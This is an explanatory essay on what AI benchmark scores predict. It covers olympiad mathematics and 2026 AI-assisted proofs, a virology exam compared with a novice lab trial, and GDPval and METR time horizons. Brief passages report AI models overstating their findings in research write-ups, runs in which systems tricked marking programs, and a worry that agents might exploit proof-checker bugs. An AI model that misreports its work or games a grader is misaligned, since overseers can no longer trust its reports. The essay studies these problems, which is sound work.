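Invariance can fail on exams too. The matrix items that were hard for Claude differed from those that were hard for people, and Sühr and colleagues doubt that invariance holds even between models. They point out that MMLU, a large benchmark of exam-style questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law can therefore raise a model's average score a lot, but that would not show that the model had become more intelligent in general.

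Exam makers can locate such failures by checking for *differential item functioning*. They compare members of two groups who have the same overall ability and look for items on which one group still does better. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies this method to people and six chatbots on a school chemistry test and a university entrance exam, with subject experts examining the flagged items. An examiner can drop such items or study what they have in common. Dropping the biased items from a personality questionnaire may leave almost none, because in Meyer and colleagues' data the bias affects how models answer nearly every item.

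## From the Mathematical Olympiad to research mathematics

Mathematics is the easiest subject in which to compare an exam score with later work, because a finished proof is right or wrong no matter who wrote it. In early 2025, sceptics warned against reading too much into AI systems' marks on hard mathematics problems. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so we can now ask how well the earlier marks predicted later work.

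### The warning

FrontierMath is a benchmark of new, unpublished problems written by experts. Its makers said that the problems demanded deep understanding and creative insight. In February 2025, James Fodor, a critic of the way researchers test language models, warned that although people may well need insight to solve them, it was an open question whether models do. Every answer in FrontierMath is a number, so markers can't tell good reasoning from a good way of guessing.

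The history of AI supported Fodor. People need intelligence to play chess and Go or to prove theorems, but for each task researchers built programs that could do it and little else.

Fodor's most interesting evidence came from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts answered 65% correctly and non-experts with internet access 34%, where guessing would give 25%. Experts did twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and about four times as well on the hardest, but language models scored about the same on both. Fodor concluded that the models were probably answering differently from people, perhaps by superficial rules.

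The figures exaggerate the contrast because GPQA's hardest set contains only questions that its experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. This guaranteed a wide gap between the two groups, while model performance played no part in the selection. The models' flat scores do suggest that they find different questions hard than people do, as with Claude's answers to the matrix items. But that difference does not by itself show that the models' method is superficial.

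Fodor also cited studies in which models failed after small changes to a problem. When researchers added irrelevant information to school arithmetic questions, accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and even o1-preview lost 17. This is better evidence that models use superficial methods, because the added information should make no difference to anyone who understands the question.

Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding from marks in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that an AI system has expert-level mathematical reasoning. They say anyone who draws this conclusion should answer whether olympiad problems cover everything that counts as reasoning, whether olympiad marks agree with other measures of it, and whether success carries over to problems in a different format. They also ask whether an emphasis on the olympiad might lead developers to neglect other skills.

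They partly change the subject when they argue against the broad claim. The claim is about *mathematical* reasoning, but the abilities they say the olympiad misses, such as common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, belong to human reasoning in general. A system might be expert at mathematics and poor at much else. Evidence from research mathematics can therefore support the claim as they word it without addressing their broader concern.

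### The olympiad record

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for students under 20. Contestants sit two papers of three problems each, with four and a half hours for each paper. Every problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants have to write proofs, and a correct final answer without a proof earns little.

That requirement made a large difference in early 2025. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues (2025) gave leading models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts mark the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the marks and the other models less than 5%, although such models were already doing well in contests that ask only for a number. Fodor's suspicion of numerical answers was justified for those models.

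The IMO results improved quickly over the same period.

| Year | System | Score | Conditions | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | People translated the problems into formal language; up to three days for a problem | Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Problems in ordinary language; contest time limit | IMO graders |
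| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | Problems in ordinary language; contest time limit; no tools or internet | Three former IMO medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 | Problems supplied after the contest, with a deadline; no human help | IMO organisers |

The 2024 score was one point short of a gold medal, and the 2025 scores were exactly the minimum for gold. In both years the lost marks were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In 2024, AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved, but not a puzzle about a snail crossing a board, which many more solved.

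AI systems first achieved perfect scores in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest model in its family. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia in the same week. Seven of the 666 human contestants scored a perfect 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The investor Deedy Das then informally tested four more systems on the problems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. He reported that all four had scored 42, but the organisers did not mark their answers.

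Contamination is much less of a worry with the IMO than it was with GPT-4's multiple-choice bar questions, because the IMO sets new problems every year. But developers can still prepare a system for the exam. Google DeepMind gave its 2025 system a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on tackling olympiad questions. Human contestants train in much the same way, often for years.

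### The research results of 2026

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the run of major research results from May 2026. That month, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on a rival proof, called the solution "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", referring to the chess computer that beat the world champion.

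A month later OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. One concerned the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, used for decades, takes about n log n steps for n measurements. OpenAI's new algorithms take very slightly fewer, and so does a related algorithm for multiplying large whole numbers, according to Scott Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. The mathematician David Harvey noted that experts had widely believed n log n to be the best possible for multiplication.

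On 24 November, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough to compute the Fourier transform of n measurements in the standard model of such calculations, and that no method can use fewer. Andreas Maier (2026) describes the result in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* For a million measurements, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. These formulas leave out constant factors, so everyday software won't necessarily run four times faster.

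The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns where a particular function equals zero, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below 10¹², and the hypothesis guarantees that the usual formula for estimating their number is off by at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he made with an internal version of the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends the statement to a large family of similar functions.

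Google DeepMind followed on 2 December with a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. In many number systems, a number can factor into primes in more than one way, and objects called class groups measure how far unique factorisation fails. The conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4.

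### What people contributed

The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents in the DeepMind project. Alpöge has described his own part in more detail, in a statement that *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. He and Claude had two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. Alpöge set the goal of combining them for the real problem and found the right situation to try it in. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

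Mathematicians had known how to do one step for a simpler version of the hypothesis but not for whole numbers. In one of its contributions, Claude proposed replacing that step with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Studying a sum with X terms would take a chain of √X links. Alpöge expected that choice alone to astonish other number theorists.

The amount of human help varied widely. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta Magazine reporting that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Quanta counts 377 of those results, and Williams counts 706 significant ones. On either count, the systems could settle many research questions with little guidance. The work on the Riemann hypothesis is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together,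 whereas the IMO forbids human help and so tests a different capability.

### Did olympiad scores predict this?

Among people, olympiad scores predict later research output. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) found that each extra point an IMO contestant scored was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.5% more citations. But before producing that research, the contestants studied at universities, where they learned the theory that the olympiad leaves out.

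The order of events among AI systems fits the same prediction. Olympiad scores rose from 28 to 35 to 42, and the major research results began between the second and third scores. But three years of scores from different companies' systems are very little evidence, and as with the bar exam, scores on almost any other hard test would fit the prediction equally well.

Developers train reasoning models by giving them many problems with checkable answers and rewarding successful attempts. More of this training should raise both olympiad marks and research ability, even if neither depends much on the other. Only a comparison of many models with similar training could show whether the two rise together because of this shared training or because one depends on the other.

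That comparison would need harder problems than the olympiad's. RedNote's lightest model and several much better-known systems have perfect scores, but neither RedNote nor Huawei produced any of the research results described above. The IMO could separate systems in 2024, but it can no longer distinguish a model that is good at contest problems from one that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

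Research also draws on abilities that the olympiad barely tests. Salaudeen and colleagues say its problems often involve advanced undergraduate techniques, but the setters choose problems that a contestant can solve with school mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, uses most of the number theory of the past fifty years, as the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta. In the worked example of an exam that rewards skill and recall, a huge memory made the score misleading. But in research mathematics, knowing fifty years of results is part of the ability, and a model can combine distant parts of the literature that few people have read together.

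However, recall alone can't explain these results. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to remember, and the expectations experts had published about multiplication were wrong. Using new mathematics is one of the strongest safeguards against contamination.

Selection is still a problem, because a list of solved problems doesn't show how many a system tried and failed to solve. The famous problems solved so far may be ones that happened to suit machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it for decades as a sign of very powerful AI. This does remove much of the suspicion of cherry-picking, but it is only one problem. Others that were also named in advance remain open, such as whether P equals NP, a central question about the limits of computation.

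The olympiad results did not lead forecasters to expect any of this. In July 2026, when systems first scored 42, forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Just before the announcement, their estimate was 2035. Some of them rarely update their numbers, as Mowshowitz points out, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. But Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A group of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

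Interpreting the machine's score exactly like a person's would have led to the same mistake. A teenager with a perfect olympiad score is a very promising mathematician but has almost no chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis within four months. A reader who expected no more of the machine would have underestimated what it and its successors were about to do. Sceptics mostly warn of the opposite error, that human exams overstate what machines can do.

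This evidence is consistent with Fodor's judgment of the models he was writing about. The systems that proved new theorems in 2026 came later and had different training, and Petrov and colleagues' results suggest that most models in early 2025 could not write proofs. But his question now has an answer for mathematics, because some machines can produce the proofs. Either solving hard problems does not take human-like insight, or those machines have it.

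### What a proof checker changes

Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, and written versions came to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. No person could have refereed it in the ordinary way, but volunteers confirmed it within about a day.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several separate programs checked the proof, and two of them have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof.

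A calculation shows how much a checker matters. Suppose that a system makes an error in one line per million when writing proofs, that the errors are independent, and that any error invalidates the proof. A proof of 17 million lines would then have about a 1 in 24 million chance (e⁻¹⁷) of being correct. A checker locates each error so that the system can try to repair it.

A proof checker also makes a low success rate useful. If a system finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand, a single attempt will almost always fail. Running a thousand attempts through a checker gives a 63% chance of finding a correct proof, and running five thousand gives a chance of over 99%. Fodor objected to something similar in RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning assignments in which test-takers could see their scores as they worked. Models tried solutions much faster than people could and reached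 good scores partly by trial and error. Such a test is suspect as a measure of insight, but mathematicians with a proof checker can use the same method to prove theorems.

The same feature helps in training, because a developer can reward correct proofs automatically, without paying an expert to judge each one. For both reasons, mathematics may suit AI unusually well, and success there may make systems look closer to doing research in general than they are.

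The checker has to be sound, or a system might be rewarded for exploiting its faults, much as Clever Hans was rewarded for reading faces. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, including bugs in Lean, and some people wondered whether an agent might exploit one instead of finding a proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he built one of the verified checkers because of this worry, though he had not seen an agent exploit a bug this way unless someone had asked it to.

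A proof checker also verifies only the formal proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The computer had verified a theorem, but readers could not take that as verification of the written argument.

People still have to make sense of the results. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how well people have understood them. The first, on a simplified model of fluids, has a readable proof. The second, a Navier–Stokes result that Williams calls stronger than OpenAI's, has a paper with a clear strategy, but the paper needs rewriting. The Riemann hypothesis result comes last because it has only the code. IMO contestants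 must write arguments that another mathematician can follow, a skill this proof does not demonstrate.

Models can also find mistakes without a formal proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which was written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers had used several AI models to identify problems in the draft. This is some evidence of mathematical judgement beyond trial and error against a checker, since an ordinary draft gives no automatic signal when an argument fails.

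### Research without a proof checker

Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a system could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI research is a more demanding comparison than wedding planning because it uses a lot of mathematics and code but has no equivalent of Lean.

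In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, asked two models to invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

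*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* distinguishes tasks in which success is easy to verify, where agents have made progress, from research, which is often much harder to judge. In its two case studies, agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors then judged the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

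These results fit the view that mathematics is a favourable case, though Epoch's task shows that the difference is one of degree. Anyone can measure how much a training method helps by running it, but each run takes time and money, the result is noisy, and it's hard to tell from a disappointing number which idea was wrong. Lean, by contrast, identifies the line where a proof fails. It also rejects proofs with gaps, whereas nothing stopped the two models from writing up a small gain as a large one.

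Epoch tested models that were already on sale, while Alpöge and Google DeepMind used internal ones. Epoch's models also worked alone, whereas Alpöge had steered Claude for months. These differences may also explain part of the gap between a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and 15% of a training method's gain. Giving an AI researcher the model Alpöge used, and as many months to steer it, would show how much.

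## A virology exam and laboratory work by novices

Lawyers, doctors and mathematicians mostly want to learn from a test how useful an AI system is. AI developers also use tests to judge how dangerous a system is, in particular whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The score influences how tightly they restrict the system. If they misread the score, they may release a dangerous system without safeguards or keep a useful one from people who need it.

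### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, describe it as a test of how well an AI system can troubleshoot complex virology experiments. The questions, many of which include images, are meant to test practical know-how that people can't simply look up online. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used part of the test, adds that virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. It describes the VCT as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out an attack.

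Unlike the bar exam, the VCT was designed to test AI, and people's scores serve only as a comparison. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

The virologists' low average is partly due to the format. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, will get 26% of the questions right (0.8⁶), while someone who is right 87% of the time will get 43%. A big difference in scores can therefore reflect a fairly small difference in knowledge.

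Comparing o3 with virologists can still lead readers to interpret its score as they would a person's. A virologist with that score could probably guide a beginner through an experiment, but o3 might not be able to.

### How developers have used such tests

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with weapons. The model's system card, the document that describes its testing, included a virology test with images. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed the new safeguards, but it "could not rule out the need" for them because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on important evaluations. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

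OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, OpenAI placed o3 below that threshold, even though o3 had outscored most virologists. Later in 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give such help. It used the same reasoning for GPT-5.

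By 2026, the developers' claims were stronger. OpenAI said that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biologists, had met the High threshold in biological and chemical evaluations. In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 listed the VCT as one of three automated tests relevant to known biological weapons. Experts had also probed the model and used it in planning exercises. Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes its threshold, but treated Mythos 5 as if it did. In September, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon.

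### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether models that did well on biology exams could help beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial, in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that modelled steps in making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or instructions.

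Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. It chose leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, partly for their VCT scores, and the models' safety filters were off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Before the results came out, 77 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) predicted them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median predictions.

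| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The trial had only nine successes, too few to measure the effect precisely. People with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

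Other results were more favourable to the models. People with access to the models got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In growing human cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without access, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial showed no sign of the large benefit that most forecasters expected.

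### Why the exam and the laboratory disagreed

In medicine, people who used chatbots often failed to benefit from the information the chatbots could provide. Beginners in the laboratory may have had the same problem. For example, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

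Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that poor communication was not the whole problem. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests experts had taken. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so some of the models' knowledge didn't reach the novices' answers. Only ten people did the written tests, though each answered many questions.

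Similar models from the same year helped novices a lot with written tasks but much less with laboratory work. This may be because laboratory work depends on manual skills and on judging things by eye, which are hard to learn from text. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation.

The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' notebooks and conversations for a core task that required some planning at a computer before the laboratory work. Many of the 56 people with models whom the original analysis had counted as requesting the right materials had also requested wrong ones, and then used those. Only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, and 12 completed the task. The success rate for the practical part may therefore have been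 as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of the 21% (12 of 56) that had made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

Some of the people with bad plans might have failed in the laboratory anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. SecureBio, which created the VCT and has some stake in the question, did this analysis with the research organisation RAND. But the notebooks are good evidence of what people used. They show that a model can do well on a virology exam and still give wrong advice at a step that needs no manual skill.

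Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit, but nobody seems to have published one yet. After learning the 2025 results, forecasters predicted that 7% of people with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026.

### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

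If a model can give a novice substantial help only when it has the practical knowledge that the VCT tests, then failing the exam is much more informative than passing it. A model without that knowledge is not dangerous in this way, but a model with it might still be harmless, because it gives bad advice on other steps or the novice can't carry out good advice.

Some invented numbers show how much more. Call a model dangerous if it could substantially help a novice to make a weapon, and suppose that there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model passes the exam 95% of the time, because even a good exam makes some mistakes. If q is the chance that a harmless model passes, then

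P(dangerous | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × q)

P(dangerous | fail) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × (1 − q))

| Chance that a harmless model passes (q) | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 17% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

In the middle row, a fail makes a model about nine times less likely to be dangerous, while a pass less than doubles the probability that it is. In the bottom row, a pass is almost no evidence of danger because nearly every model passes. A pass can also be strong evidence, as in the top row, but only if harmless models rarely pass.

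Nobody knows q for the VCT, because nobody has a collection of models already known to be dangerous or harmless. Active Site's trial suggests q isn't small, since models with excellent exam scores gave novices no large measured benefit. Ho and Berg similarly find that low scores on biology benchmarks in general are reassuring but high scores are "highly ambiguous". METR says developers could use these benchmarks to help rule out risks while models did worse than experts, but benchmarks alone aren't enough now that models do better.

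Even a failing score is reassuring only if the model lacks the knowledge, but a model may also fail because it refuses to answer. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related tests, but did better than a newer model on the questions they answered. A user who got around the refusals could obtain knowledge that a low score had hidden. For this reason, Anthropic ran the VCT on a version of Mythos 5 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

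The same reasoning applies to the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size, with so few successes, had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the models tripled the odds or had no effect. If the trial had a 5% chance of a false positive, a nonsignificant result should lower their estimate of the probability of a tripling from 50% to about 22%. If they had considered a doubling instead, their estimate should fall only to about 40%. The forecasters' median predictions imply that the odds would be about 2.7 times as high with models. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against the benefit they expected, but weak evidence against a smaller one that could still matter.

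### Acting on the exam anyway

A developer might reasonably restrict a model that is probably harmless, because restricting a harmless model does less harm than releasing a dangerous one without safeguards. Suppose that adding safeguards loses 1 unit of usefulness and that releasing a dangerous model without them does 20 units of harm. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 20, or 5%.

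In the example, that chance was 10% before the exam, so the developer should already have been planning to use safeguards. The exam changes that plan only if the model fails. In the middle row, a pass raises the chance to 17%, while a fail lowers it to 1.1%, which is low enough to release the model without safeguards. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 4, when better scores meant it no longer had grounds to leave the stricter safeguards off.

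Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explicitly argues for caution on the grounds that the possible harms are unequal. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. It knew that this would frustrate legitimate users, but thought that misuse could be catastrophic. By then it was also making the stronger claim that its assessments showed Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user. A developer can't undo an outbreak, but it can relax safeguards later, as Anthropic did two months after the launch, when it changed the filters so that they sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

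Another reason to act early is that laboratory trials are slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. Good safeguards can also take months to build. A developer that waited for laboratory evidence about each model would get it long after the model came into use. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI accordingly describes safeguards it was putting in place while still planning laboratory studies. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals may be relying too heavily on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience.

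One objection is that the safeguards hinder legitimate research. In August 2026, Fable 5 still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If that delays a treatment, patients suffer, and the ratio of 20 to 1 may be far too high. Real attackers also need equipment and materials. Active Site supplied these, and a written exam can't test whether someone could obtain them.

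The forecasters put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage at 0.3%, and lowered it to 0.2% after seeing the trial's results. Their estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. That is 0.4 percentage points above their first estimate, which for a trillion-dollar loss adds $4 billion in expected damage. Few written exams inform decisions with so much at stake. The figure is rough, though, because the forecasters disagreed widely and it covers every cause of such an outbreak, not just one company's model.

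A more serious objection is that "we can't rule it out" will apply to every leading model from now on. It can justify some safeguards, and on the evidence of 2025 it was enough to justify those on Opus 4. But neither it nor an exam that every leading model passes can show whether a developer should block nearly all biology questions or only a few. METR proposes laboratory trials about twice a year to check what the exam scores mean, with exams for the models released in between. This would work only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do once people have downloaded the model.

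## Tests built from paid work

Active Site needed a long, expensive trial to find out what high virology scores meant for novices in a laboratory. The tracking view suggests a more direct approach, replacing the exam with a sample of the work. Similarly, an employer hiring a typist can ask applicants to type a page without deciding whether typing is one ability or several.

OpenAI's GDPval compares an AI system's finished work with a professional's. METR's *time horizon* measures how long a job a system can complete, counting length as the time a skilled person needs.

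### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built a test called GDPval. They picked nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American gross domestic product (GDP), and 44 occupations within them that people do mostly at a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied their own finished version of each. In one task, a manufacturing engineer has to design a stand for a cable reel and present the design in slides. Other experts in the same occupation compare the professional's version with the AI system's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

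OpenAI usually reports the share of comparisons that the AI system wins or ties, so a system as good as the professionals would score above 50% if there were any ties. For example, if they tied 20% of the time and each won 40%, the system would score 60%. When OpenAI published the test in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%, so the professionals were still ahead. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4, so the professionals won only 17% of comparisons.

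Some leaderboards instead give GDPval results as Elo ratings, a system from chess that depends only on who beats whom. A model rated d points above another should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. When models compete only with each other, these ratings contain no human yardstick at all, but they also can't show whether even the best model's work is good enough to use.

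GDPval supplies the files and instructions for each task at the start, so someone has already worked out what the client wants. Similarly, a medical exam question includes the patient's history, so the test-taker doesn't have to take it.

### The time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is two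 hours, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the remaining steps. An AI system attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the marking program instead of doing the task. METR then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task. In one way of writing it,

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

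Here t is the time the task takes a human, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system should succeed half the time. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 137 minutes. If k were 0.6, a figure chosen for illustration, GPT-5 would have a 77% chance of success on a 34-minute task and a 23% chance on a nine-hour one. Its 80% horizon would be about 28 minutes.

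AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of two hours does not mean that the system works for two hours.

In METR's first study, which covered models from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

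### The human yardstick in the time horizon

METR's formula is nearly the same as the item response formula that exam makers use. It replaces the candidate's ability with the logarithm of the horizon, and the item's difficulty with the logarithm of the human time. Exam makers estimate difficulty from test takers' answers, whereas METR sets it in advance from how long people need. METR therefore assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines in a regular way.

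Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how human time converts into difficulty for AI. Difficulty rose fairly regularly with human time at most lengths, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth in horizons since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has been above 30 minutes, so the flat range can't explain it.

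Tasks that take people the same time can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of 137 minutes is an average over tasks that it could do reliably and others that it could not do at all.

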